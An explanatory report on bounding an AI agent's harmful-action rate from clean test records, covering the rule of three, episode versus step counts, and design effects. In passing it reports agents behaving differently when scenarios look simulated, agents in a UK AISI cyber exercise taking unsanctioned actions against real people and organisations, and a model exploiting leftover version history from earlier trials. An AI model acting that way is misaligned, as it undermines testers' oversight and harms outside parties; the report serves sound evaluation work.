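# Bounding an AI agent's failure rate from clean test steps when the steps are correlated

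## What a clean test record can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, searching a database or sending an email, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Before a developer deploys an agent, testers run it on many tasks to look for harmful behaviour, and sometimes they find none. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a finite test can easily miss a rare failure. Testers can work out how high the rate could be while still producing a clean test reasonably often. This calculation is simple when trials are independent. The actions an agent takes within one task are not independent, so a clean record of many thousands of actions may support a much weaker claim than its size suggests.

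A *step* is one action or tool call (a request to an outside program) by the agent, together with the reasoning that leads to it. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent from a fresh start. A *failure* is a step of a kind that the testers decided beforehand to count as harmful, such as deleting files that nobody asked the agent to touch. A *clean record* is a test record with no observed failures.

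The per-step failure rate, p, is the long-run share of steps that are failures. The per-episode failure rate, θ, is the probability that an episode contains at least one failure. An episode with five failing steps counts five times towards p and once towards θ. A metric's published name doesn't reliably show which rate it measures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, defines its "Unsafe Tool-call Rate" as the proportion of episodes that contain unsafe tool calls, so the metric measures θ although its name suggests p.

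A safety argument, a developer's case that a system is safe enough to use, may use either rate. Someone who hands an agent a whole task wants to know θ. The per-step rate is useful for comparing agents whose episodes differ in length, and for settings where each action carries its own risk. Engineers in other fields also choose their units by the kind of exposure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and an industrial standard that caps a probability of dangerous failure. It measures an agent's compliance as the share of tasks without a violation, which is 1 − θ.

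The step count is also attractive because it is larger. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a study of how agents decide that a task is finished, each policy compared made 288 decisions, eight for each of 36 tasks. Quoting 288 would have made the record look larger, but the main hypothesis test used only 36 outcomes per policy, each recording whether any of the eight decisions on a task wrongly declared it complete.

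The running example here is a hypothetical test of 500 episodes with 40 steps each, 20,000 steps in all, and no failures. The round numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. The closest published records count whole runs rather than individual steps. IT Brief Australia, a trade news outlet, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories (records of single runs) over five months, and that no real conversation reached the monitor's highest severity level. On a far smaller scale, *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover when their tools break, reports 0 unsafe runs out of 144 for one of its configurations.

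### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper confidence bound is the largest p under which a clean record would still occur with probability of at least 5%, so it is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

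and the solution is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The approximation is good even for short series. At n = 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) uses this comparison to reassure surgeons.

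For the running example, the rule gives a bound of 3/500 = 0.6% per episode if episodes are independent, and 3/20,000 = 0.015% per step if all 20,000 steps are. If all the steps are independent, the two bounds are equivalent, because 40 steps at 0.015% each give an episode a 0.6% chance of containing a failure. Counting steps instead of episodes therefore doesn't lower the bound for a user who hands over a whole task.

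The method works at any confidence level. At level 1 − α, the exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n), and the constant 3 becomes −ln α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends a general formula like this over the rule of three because the choice of level can matter when the data come from a small pilot. In the example, the levels compare as follows.

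| Confidence | Constant | Bound per episode (n = 500) | Bound per step if all are independent (n = 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.46% | 0.012% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.60% | 0.015% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.023% |

Keeping the same bound while moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials. Many statistical packages return a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error probability at each end. With no failures, this raises the constant from 3 to 3.7 and the bound per episode to 0.74%. The one-sided constant of 3 is the natural choice because the lower limit is zero when there are no failures, but a reader comparing two reports should check that both used it.

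The rule comes from medicine, where a run of patients without a complication raises the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, describes its exact origin as unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues later applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the clean record was still compatible with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in 12 of every 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single such series.

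### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, over many tests, the method gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time. Suppose an agent's true failure rate θ is 1%. A test of 500 independent episodes would come out clean with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and testers who got that record would publish a bound of 0.6% and be wrong. If θ is 0.6%, a clean record turns up about 5% of the time. If θ is 0.2%, or one failing episode in every 500 on average, it turns up 37% of the time, which is a good reason not to read a clean record as evidence that the rate is zero.

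The same guarantee holds when the test finds some failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as graders, gives a short proof for the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound. This bound is the highest failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one has at least a 5% chance. If the true rate is above the bound, a result that good had less than a 5% chance. Whatever the true rate is, results that improbable occur at most 5% of the time, so the bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

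The clean record alone does not imply that θ is below 0.6% with probability 95%, because a probability for θ requires a prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about θ before the test. Borko Jovanovic and Paul Levy showed in 1997 that under a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, θ is below about 3/(n + 1) with 95% probability after n clean trials. For 500 episodes, this is almost the same as 3/500, so the common misreading causes little numerical error for someone who holds the uniform prior. Hardly anyone does, since it assigns a 50% probability to the agent failing in more than half of its episodes.

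*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines how much the prior matters. It uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and Winkler and colleagues build a prior around that figure, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, the 95% point is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value, and the probability that the next patient will have a serious reaction is 0.022%.

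A prior can also give an estimate above the confidence bound. If an earlier version of an AI agent failed in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and that history gets full weight for the new version, 500 clean episodes bring the estimate down only to 20 in 1,500, or 1.3%, which is more than twice the confidence bound. With no failures in the new version's tests, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and the developer and an outside reviewer may well disagree about how much an earlier version reveals about its successor. This report uses the confidence bound mainly to avoid that disagreement, although the bound ignores real knowledge where there is some.

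The 0.6% bound is the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible, not a best estimate. The estimate that fits the record most closely is zero. Using the bound in a further calculation in order to be cautious can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn screening test that had produced no false alarms in about 13,000 babies when it flagged the daughter of one of them. With the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder came out at about 2%. With their average estimate of that rate, it was about 5%, so the "conservative" input made the disorder look less likely. The same problem arises in agent testing whenever someone uses a bound from a clean record as a monitor's false-alarm rate, because assuming a high rate makes each real alert easier to dismiss.

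### What the rule takes for granted

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that every trial has the same failure probability p, but some agent tasks are much riskier than others. If the trials are independent, the bound still holds for the mean failure rate. For a given mean, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal, so unequal rates only make the bound more cautious. The bound does not cover any particular kind of task, though. If 5 of the 500 test episodes involved moving money, those 5 clean episodes alone put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for money-moving tasks at 45%.

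The rule also assumes that the test resembles use. In a joint exercise, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran three agents through scenarios modelled on real deployments, and the report from Singapore AISI (2026) lists "simulation-aware behavior" among the findings. An agent that responds differently when a setting looks simulated may have one failure rate in the test and another in use. A larger n only tightens the bound on the test rate, and no constant in the formula corrects for the difference between the two rates.

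A clean record also depends on the checker, which is the person, rule or model that labels steps or episodes as failures. The exercise in Singapore and South Korea also found gaps in how automated judges interpreted what they read. The zero in *AgentFaultBench* comes from automated rules, without human labels of harm, and the same table identifies a strictly safe success in only 44 of the 144 runs. Many of the other 100 may have failed at the task without doing damage, but the bound of about 2% applies only to the rate of runs that the rules would mark unsafe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? Both questions also apply to agents. Accounting for failures that the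 checker missed raises the bound, and testers can estimate by how much if they measure the checker's accuracy.

The 0.6% per-episode figure assumes that episodes are independent, which testers can largely arrange by restarting the agent and varying the task. The 0.015% per-step figure also assumes that steps within an episode are independent, which they are not, so the episode is the safer unit to count. All 40 steps of an episode serve one task, so if the task tempts the agent to take a harmful shortcut, it does so at many of them. The steps also share a context, the text that the model reads before each action, so a misleading instruction near the top stays in view until the end. An agent that wrongly concludes at step 12 that it has permission to change a live database will probably act on that conclusion at step 13. Similarly, a harmless start in an easy task makes a harmless continuation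 more likely.

Failures bunched like this in a real incident. In July 2026, some agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) left their cyber-security exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI had run the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. If each action had been equally likely to occur in any run, independently of the others, about 18 runs would have been affected. The runs involved several models, and differences between them could explain some of the bunching, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one step on the next. Whatever the cause, bunching means that the steps cannot be counted as independent tests.

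In the extreme case, where an episode's steps either all fail or all pass, the result of step 1 determines the results of steps 2 to 40. The 20,000 clean steps would then contain only 500 independent trials, and the 95% bound on p would be 0.6%, forty times the bound for 20,000 independent steps. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and even a correlation between steps that looks negligible can raise the bound substantially.

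## Counting episodes first: the per-episode bound

A clean test doesn't show how strongly the agent's steps depend on one another, but testers can bound the per-episode failure rate, θ, without knowing this. The episodes must be independent of each other, so testers have to decide what counts as one episode before they calculate anything.

### Where one episode ends

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) call the unit of testing a run. Simple statistical methods require that a run be equally likely to fail whether or not the previous run failed, and real programs break this condition for several reasons. A failure may corrupt internal variables that are not reset between runs, which makes the next run more likely to fail. A computer that is overloaded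 during one run is probably still overloaded during the next. In control software, successive inputs are close together, so once they enter a region that the program handles badly, they tend to stay there. Failures therefore cluster, and testers who ignore this will underestimate the failure rate per run.

They think the least troublesome remedy is to start the software afresh for each run and let it continue until it finishes a natural unit of work or fails. For spacecraft software whose operations depend strongly on one another, they recommend using a whole mission, or a whole phase of one, as the run. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, allow the same choice for any program with memory, where one "invocation" can cover a long series of rounds in which the program reads data, changes its internal state and produces output.

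They also mention an alternative, which is to treat each round as a separate invocation and count the program's starting state as part of the input. For an agent, each step would then be a trial whose input includes everything in the context. Testers could count these trials as independent only if they drew the contexts independently, but in a 40-step episode, each context after the first contains almost all of the one before. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, had already called independence between successive executions of iterative programs "often false", and an agent is an iterative program of this kind.

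Strigini and Littlewood call an event a renewal point if the software's behaviour after it is a fresh repetition of the same random process. Each new episode should begin at a renewal point. Closing one task and opening another is not enough, because an agent can carry information from one task to the next.

Memory is the most obvious source of dependence between episodes. Some agents write notes that later runs can read. If an agent notes during episode 7 that a certain command triggers a warning, episodes 8 to 500 all start with that note, and their clean results partly repeat what episode 7 already showed.

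A reused sandbox (the isolated computing environment in which testers run the agent) can have the same effect even if the agent has no memory feature. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every trial, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make trials fail together. Leftovers can also help the agent, as in some of Anthropic's internal tests, where its model Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. In a safety test, a half-finished or completed job from an earlier run might remove the temptation that the task was meant to present.

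*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, uses a thorough reset. Each of its 9,600 episodes starts in a fresh container, a disposable copy of the whole software environment, with its own configuration directory, so that conversation state, cached context and changed files cannot carry over. To check that a reset works, LatticeFlow, a vendor of AI testing tools, describes giving the agent a secret in one session and testing whether it knows the secret in the next. The check also involves planting a marked file and scanning every tool result in the later session for the mark. An agent could pass both tests and still share something else between sessions, such as an email account or a database outside the sandbox.

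Two tasks in one continued conversation belong to the same episode even if the files are reset between them, because the model still reads the earlier exchange. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in several of the models it covers, a history of correct steps made a later policy violation more likely. In the paper's example episode, the agent makes no wrong step before it reaches the restricted item. An agent that has handled nine requests correctly may therefore be more likely to violate policy on the tenth than a fresh agent would be. Testers who count the tenth request as a separate episode will misjudge both the number of trials and the risk.

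The effect on the bound can be large. If the 500 episodes in the running example were 50 conversations with ten tasks each, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8% per conversation.

Splitting such a test into 500 fresh starts would bring the episode count back to 500, but this helps only if users also start fresh. Strigini and Littlewood advise testers to choose a stretch of execution that will be independent of the next one in real operation, and then to test under the same conditions. If a deployed assistant keeps its memory for a week, the natural episode is a week of use. If testers reset the agent where real use would not, the bound is valid but applies to a different failure rate from the one in real use. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a command-line sandbox and found that results from clean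 starts mispredicted live runs when the agents shared a workspace.

When restarting is impractical, Strigini and Littlewood suggest sampling runs that are far apart in one long execution. In their example of a telephone switch, each call changes the switch's records but probably has only a short-lived effect on later failures, so calls that are far apart are almost independent. This argument is weaker for agents, because text near the top of an agent's context can influence step 400 as well as step 4, unless the system has since deleted or summarised it.

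Some links between episodes remain even after a perfect reset. For example, the 2,160 episodes in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) are 24 repetitions of each of 90 tasks, so the paper uses the task as its unit of analysis. The calculations below assume episodes are independent.

### The bound on θ

With N independent episodes as the trials, the exact formula for a clean record gives the upper bound

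θ_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is 0.597% for 500 episodes. Neither the number of steps nor the correlation between them appears in the formula.

For example, suppose two agents each fail in 0.6% of their episodes. The first takes one harmful step in each failed episode, and the second takes a harmful step at all 40 opportunities. The second agent produces 40 times as many harmful steps, but both have the same chance, about 5%, of completing 500 episodes without a failure. A test that records only whether each episode contains a failure cannot distinguish the two agents, and it does not need to in order to bound θ.

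For many purposes θ is also the rate that matters. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses strict success over the whole episode as its main measure instead of accuracy per turn, because one omitted or repeated action fails the user whatever happens on the other turns. Strigini and Littlewood use a spacecraft to show when each kind of rate matters. If each failure loses one photograph, the operator wants the average number of failures. If the first failure could end the mission, the operator wants to know how often a burst of failures begins, and the length of the burst is irrelevant. For an agent, leaking a customer's data is usually closer to losing the mission, and sending a badly formatted message is closer to losing a photograph.

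Calibrating safety controls on whole episodes has a similar benefit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses a runtime guard that allows or blocks each tool call according to a threshold. One way to keep the expected share of unsafe episodes below a target δ is to limit the guard's miss rate at each of the H steps to δ/H, which is 0.025% for a 1% target and 40 steps. If the developer instead calibrates the threshold on whole episodes, drawn in the same way as those in deployment, δ no longer has to be divided by H.

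*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the failure rate by counting episodes in this way. It tests control policies, which are programs that learn by trial and error to steer simulated robots, rather than language-model agents, but the statistical problem is the same. A customer receives a policy from a vendor, can see only its inputs and outputs, and has to decide whether to accept it. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget the customer sets. The researchers reset the simulator to a new random state and redraw all the noise before every episode to justify treating the episodes as independent.

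When there are no failures, GS and colleagues use the formula above at 90% confidence, with 0.1 in place of 0.05, so 45 clean episodes support a failure rate below 5%. The main experiments use 10,000 episodes for each policy and setting. One policy, which controls a simulated ant, never exceeded the safety budget, and the reported bound on its rate of doing so is 0.04%. The simple formula would give 0.023%, but they want their guarantees to hold for nine noise settings at once, so they divide the 10% error allowance among the settings. The same policy missed its goal in 0.81% of episodes, so the bound on failures of either kind is 1.04%.

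The zero in this result depends on the budget. The policy did incur some safety cost, averaging about 30 per episode against a budget of 100 in one set of noise-free runs. When GS and colleagues lowered the budget to 25, the average bound on its failures of either kind under adversarial noise rose from 3% to 80%. Running more episodes would not have changed the bound that much. The definition of failure used here counts an episode as a failure if it has even one harmful step, so the budget is zero.

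The per-episode bound makes fewer assumptions than most alternatives, but testers still have to defend its assumptions, including that episodes are independent and that the test resembles actual use. A clean record cannot confirm either of these. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, similarly warns that those bounds hold only under modelling assumptions that the audits themselves do not test.

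### Why the naive per-step figure gives the same answer

Suppose a tester ignores all this and treats the 20,000 steps as independent trials. The naive per-step bound is

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(Nm)),

or 0.015%. The tester then works out the chance that a 40-step episode contains a failure, again assuming independence. Since 1 − p_U = 0.05^(1/(Nm)), raising it to the power m cancels the m in the exponent:

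(1 − p_U)^m = 0.05^(m/(Nm)) = 0.05^(1/N),

and therefore

1 − (1 − p_U)^m = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) = θ_U.

The tester gets exactly the right per-episode bound, 0.597%, from a wrong assumption. The match is exact for every N and m, however strongly the steps depend on one another, because it follows from the two formulas alone.

The tester has wrongly assumed independence twice, and the two errors work in opposite directions. Treating the 20,000 test steps as independent makes the per-step rate look too low. Compounding that rate over 40 steps as if they were independent then overstates how quickly risk builds up within an episode. Strigini and Littlewood describe both errors for software in general. Positive correlation between test runs makes the estimated failure rate per run too optimistic, while positive correlation in operation makes a prediction built from a correct failure rate per run too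 pessimistic. They say that when both are present, the prediction may be wrong in either direction. With a clean record and episodes of the same length in test and use, the two errors cancel completely.

Because of this cancellation, a report's per-task bound can be sound even when the per-step bound behind it is not. If a developer states that 20,000 clean steps give a bound of 0.015% per step, and that a 40-step task therefore fails at most 0.6% of the time, the per-task claim is sound as long as the steps came from 500 independent episodes of 40 steps. The per-step claim goes beyond the evidence. It implies at most about 150 failing steps in the next million, but the test results are compatible with nearly 6,000 if failures come in long runs. The cancellation also breaks down at other episode lengths, because compounding the per-step bound over 200 steps assumes an independence that 40-step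 episodes did not test.

### From the episode back to the step

Some readers do need a per-step rate, and the link between the two rates requires no assumption about independence. Let b be the mean number of failing steps in an episode that has at least one. The expected number of failing steps per episode can be written in two ways. There are m steps, each of which fails with long-run frequency p, so the expected number is mp. Alternatively, an episode contains a failure with probability θ and then has b failing steps on average, so the expected number is θb. Equating the two gives

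p = θb/m.

A failing episode has at least one failing step and at most m, so b lies between 1 and m, and p lies between θ/m and θ. After a clean record, θ is at most about 3/N, so the upper bound on p lies between 3/(Nm) and 3/N, or between 0.015% and 0.6% in the running example. Without further information, only 3/N is safe, because any lower value assumes that b is less than m.

The table shows the bound on p for four patterns of failure.

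| What happens in a failing episode | b | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful step | 1 | 0.015% |
| Three or four harmful steps | 3.5 | 0.05% |
| Failure starts at a random step and continues to the end | 20.5 | 0.31% |
| Every step is harmful | 40 | 0.60% |

At the low end, failures are isolated. For example, the agent sends one confidential file to the wrong address and then behaves properly, or a safeguard ends the episode at the first harmful action. Failures would also be isolated if steps were independent. If each step failed independently at the naive rate of 0.015%, a failing episode would contain 1.003 failing steps on average, because a second failure within the same 40 steps would be very rare.

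At the high end, the cause of failure is present from the start and affects everything the agent does. An agent that logs in with credentials it has no right to use, and then sends every request under them, may fail at all 40 steps, even if no step causes the next. Strigini and Littlewood describe missions whose failure rate is constant within each mission but high in some and low in others, for reasons the testers can't see. An agent with a few very dangerous tasks among many harmless ones would behave like this, and b would be large.

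The limited evidence on real agents points to values between the two ends. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* analyses 170 unsafe episodes, and in 93 of them the first unsafe behaviour came within the agent's first two turns. More failures could follow such an early one, but the count does not show how many later turns were unsafe. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which describes a tool that checks agent records against the rules in their instructions, gives a more direct illustration. A Claude model handling simulated customer-service tasks was not supposed to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, but the paper reports 449 violations of this rule across 128 of 140 episodes. If both counts cover the same episodes, b was about 3.5. But this was a minor breach of format that occurred in most episodes, and rare, serious failures may bunch quite differently.

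The value of b also depends on how the checker labels steps. Suppose an agent copies private data into a file at step 5 and reads the file at steps 6 to 20. A checker that flags only the copying records one failure, while one that flags every use of the data records 16. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), a fixed mapping from coarse labels to fine ones produced a measured correlation of nearly 1 between two stages of an agent, regardless of what the models had learned. Changing the labeling rule does not change θ as long as the checker still flags the same episodes.

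That paper also describes positive dependence between steps as an advantage when a single failing step spoils the whole run. This is consistent with the warnings above, because the advantage holds for a fixed p, whereas a clean test bounds θ. If p is known to be 0.015%, θ is 0.6% when steps are independent but only 0.015% when all failures fall in the same episodes. For a given θ, bunching failures in the same episodes raises p.

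Episodes in a real test rarely all have the same length. The bound on θ stays the same because it counts episodes, not steps, but it now describes an average over the mix of lengths in the test. The per-step relation holds with the mean length in place of m, and the identity holds if the naive rate is compounded over the mean length. The upper end of the range for p does change, because failing episodes may be longer than average. If episodes average 40 steps but the failing ones run to 120, with a failure at every step, p can reach three times θ, and its bound rises from 0.6% to 1.8%. This is a realistic worry for agents, since an agent that has gone wrong may keep retrying long after a successful run would have finished.

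A clean record cannot be used to estimate b, because it contains no failing episodes in which to count failing steps. The 500 episodes bound how often failures begin, so any bound on p below 0.6% needs other evidence about how long failures last.

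## Correcting a per-step bound with the intraclass correlation

A tester who wants a per-step bound below 0.6% needs to measure how failures cluster within episodes. Survey statisticians and medical researchers have for decades measured clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ, a single number that describes how alike people in the same household or patients at the same clinic are. In an agent test, the episode corresponds to the household and the steps to its members. Given ρ, a short formula converts 20,000 correlated steps into a smaller number of independent ones, and the rule of three then applies to that number. But the formula is derived from a variance, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, so testers need to check the formula before applying it to a clean record.

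### What ρ measures

Let Y = 1 for a step that fails and Y = 0 for a step that passes. Each step fails with probability p, so Y has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation is the ordinary correlation between two steps of the same episode:

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The numerator is the probability that both steps fail minus p², which is what that probability would be if the steps were independent. So ρ is 0 when steps are independent. It is 1 when the steps of an episode always fail or pass together, because both then fail with probability p. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, interpret ρ as the proportion of the total variance that lies between clusters, where a cluster is any group of related observations.

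When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that one step fails given that another step of the same episode has failed. From the definition of ρ, that probability is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is tiny. So if ρ is 0.1 and a reviewer finds one harmful step in a 40-step episode, the reviewer should expect about 10% of the other 39 steps, or 3.9, to be harmful too.

By the same definition, ρ cannot be far below zero. The probability that two steps both fail cannot be negative, so ρ is at least −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.00015 when p is 0.015%. A safeguard that stops the agent after its first harmful action makes ρ negative, but too slightly to bring the per-step bound noticeably below the value for independent steps.

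Rutterford and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation, ρ, for yes/no outcomes unless the proportion is very small, and harmful steps are usually very rare. A value of ρ measured where failures are common may not hold where they are rare, which makes it harder to choose a value for a clean test.

### Kish's design effect

The number of failing steps in an episode, K, is the sum of m values of Y. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. There are m variances of p(1 − p) each. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different steps, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). So

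Var(K) = mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the steps were independent, the variance would be only mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish set out in a 1965 textbook. Adding up N independent episodes multiplies both variances by N, so correlation inflates the variance of a failure rate estimated from the whole test by the same factor. For 40 steps and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 4.9. This is also the expected number of harmful steps in the reviewer's episode, counting the one already found and 3.9 more.

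The variance of an estimated rate is inversely proportional to the number of independent trials, so a test whose variance is 4.9 times too large is as precise as an independent test with 4.9 times fewer steps. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = Nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The table applies it to the 500 episodes of 40 steps, with the 95% upper bound on p taken as 3/n_eff.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on p |
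|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 14,388 | 0.021% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4,082 | 0.073% |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 976 | 0.31% |
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 0.60% |

The ends of the table match the range from the previous section, 3/(Nm) to 3/N. Even a small ρ matters if episodes are long. McCarthy (2008), in *The Calculation of the 97.5% Upper Confidence Bound*, quotes the statistician J. M. Bland, who pointed out that a correlation of 0.001 in clusters of 500 gives a design effect of 1.5. If testers ignored that correlation in an agent that works for 500 steps per episode, their bound would be about a third too low.

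The formula does not require every pair of steps to be equally correlated. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it for a different kind of cluster, many answers from a language model to the same question, and show that it holds for any pattern of correlations if ρ is the mean over all pairs and every answer has the same chance of being correct. This is useful for agents, where neighbouring steps are probably more alike than distant ones. But if the correlation fades with distance, the mean falls as episodes get longer, so one value of ρ will not be right for every episode length.

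When ρ does stay the same, longer episodes soon add little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches N/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the 500 episodes can never be equivalent to more than 5,000 independent steps, and at 40 steps each they are already equivalent to 4,082. Bay and Yearick call the limit of 1/ρ per cluster the "correlation ceiling" and show that a cluster reaches half of it after (1 − ρ)/ρ observations, which is nine steps here. The fortieth step of an episode adds only about 0.04 of an independent step. Doubling every episode to 80 steps would lower the bound only from 0.073% to 0.067%, whereas doubling the number of episodes would halve it.

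The design effect depends on the episode length m, so a published value is valid for only one episode length. For this reason, PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on planning prevalence surveys, prefers to quote ρ. In its example, 250 people sampled at several sites have a design effect of 5.56 and give about as much information as 44 independent people, but a survey with twice as many people per site would have roughly twice the design effect. Similarly, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 4.9 for 40-step episodes and 20.9 for 200-step episodes.

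The bound from a clean record is also more sensitive to the design effect than an ordinary estimate is. When a test contains some failures, the width of the confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes the interval about 22.5% wider. In McCarthy's worked example, a comparison of death rates across 29 medical practices, the design effect was 8.14 and the standard error rose by a factor of 2.85. On a clean record the bound is 3/n_eff, so it grows in proportion to the design effect, rising by 50% in Anglin's example and about eightfold in McCarthy's. Someone used to ordinary surveys may therefore underestimate how much a given design effect raises the bound from a clean test.

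*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies the reliability of AI agents, reports design effects for whole runs rather than steps. For 19 combinations of agent and test condition, it estimates how much the outcome of one run depends on the runs just before it. The largest design effect is 1.15, and many are below 1. The paper then recalculates its certified floors, which are lower limits on the agents' reliability, with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and they fall by at most 2.69 percentage points. These results suggest that successive runs of those agents were close to independent, but they don't show how strongly steps within one run are correlated. Testers can still use the paper's method of assuming a larger design effect than the data show and reporting how far the bound moves.

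### Why standard error formulas return zero

Testers usually don't have to supply ρ, because statistical software estimates the effect of clustering from the data. But none of the common estimation methods work when the data contain no failures.

A cluster-robust standard error starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a correction for pairs of observations in the same cluster. To compute the correction, the software multiplies the two observations' distances from the overall mean for each pair, then sums the products. In a clean record every observation is 0, so the mean, the distances and the sum are all 0. The ordinary standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(Nm)), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, is also 0. The interval around the estimate of zero therefore has no width, whatever the correlation.

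*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same collapse in evaluations of language models, where a model sometimes gets every question right or every question wrong. The usual error bars for large samples rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). On a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, these error bars either had zero width or extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

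The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails when every episode is clean. To respect clustering, a tester draws 500 whole episodes at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, calculates the failure rate, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. But when all the episodes are clean, every resample has a failure rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Software that reports this interval without a warning gives readers the impression that the failure rate is certain to be zero.

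Estimating ρ from the clean record doesn't help either. The correlation is the share of the variance that lies between episodes, and a clean record has no variance, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. Anglin's general formula for the effective sample size, p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance of p̂, also gives zero divided by zero. If the tester takes ρ from another source, the p̂(1 − p̂) terms cancel before substituting p̂ = 0, leaving Kish's formula.

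Anglin proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one invented cluster (here, an episode) with one success and one failure before resampling. In Anglin's simulations, this brought intervals closer to their nominal reliability when performance was high and samples were small. But for a clean test, the bound depends on how many failures the invented episode contains, so the tester in effect chooses b, the number of failing steps in a failing episode, without noticing. In the running example, resamples contain the invented episode once on average and three times at the 95th percentile. Three failing steps in about 20,000 give a bound of 0.015%, the same as for independent steps, even though the tester resampled whole episodes. If the invented episode had contained 40 failing steps, the bound would have been 0.6%.

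### Can a variance formula handle a zero count?

If ρ comes from outside the test, Kish's formula gives a positive bound. But the formula is designed to match a variance, while the bound depends on the probability that the test contains no failures. Two distributions of the failure count can have the same mean and variance but assign different probabilities to zero.

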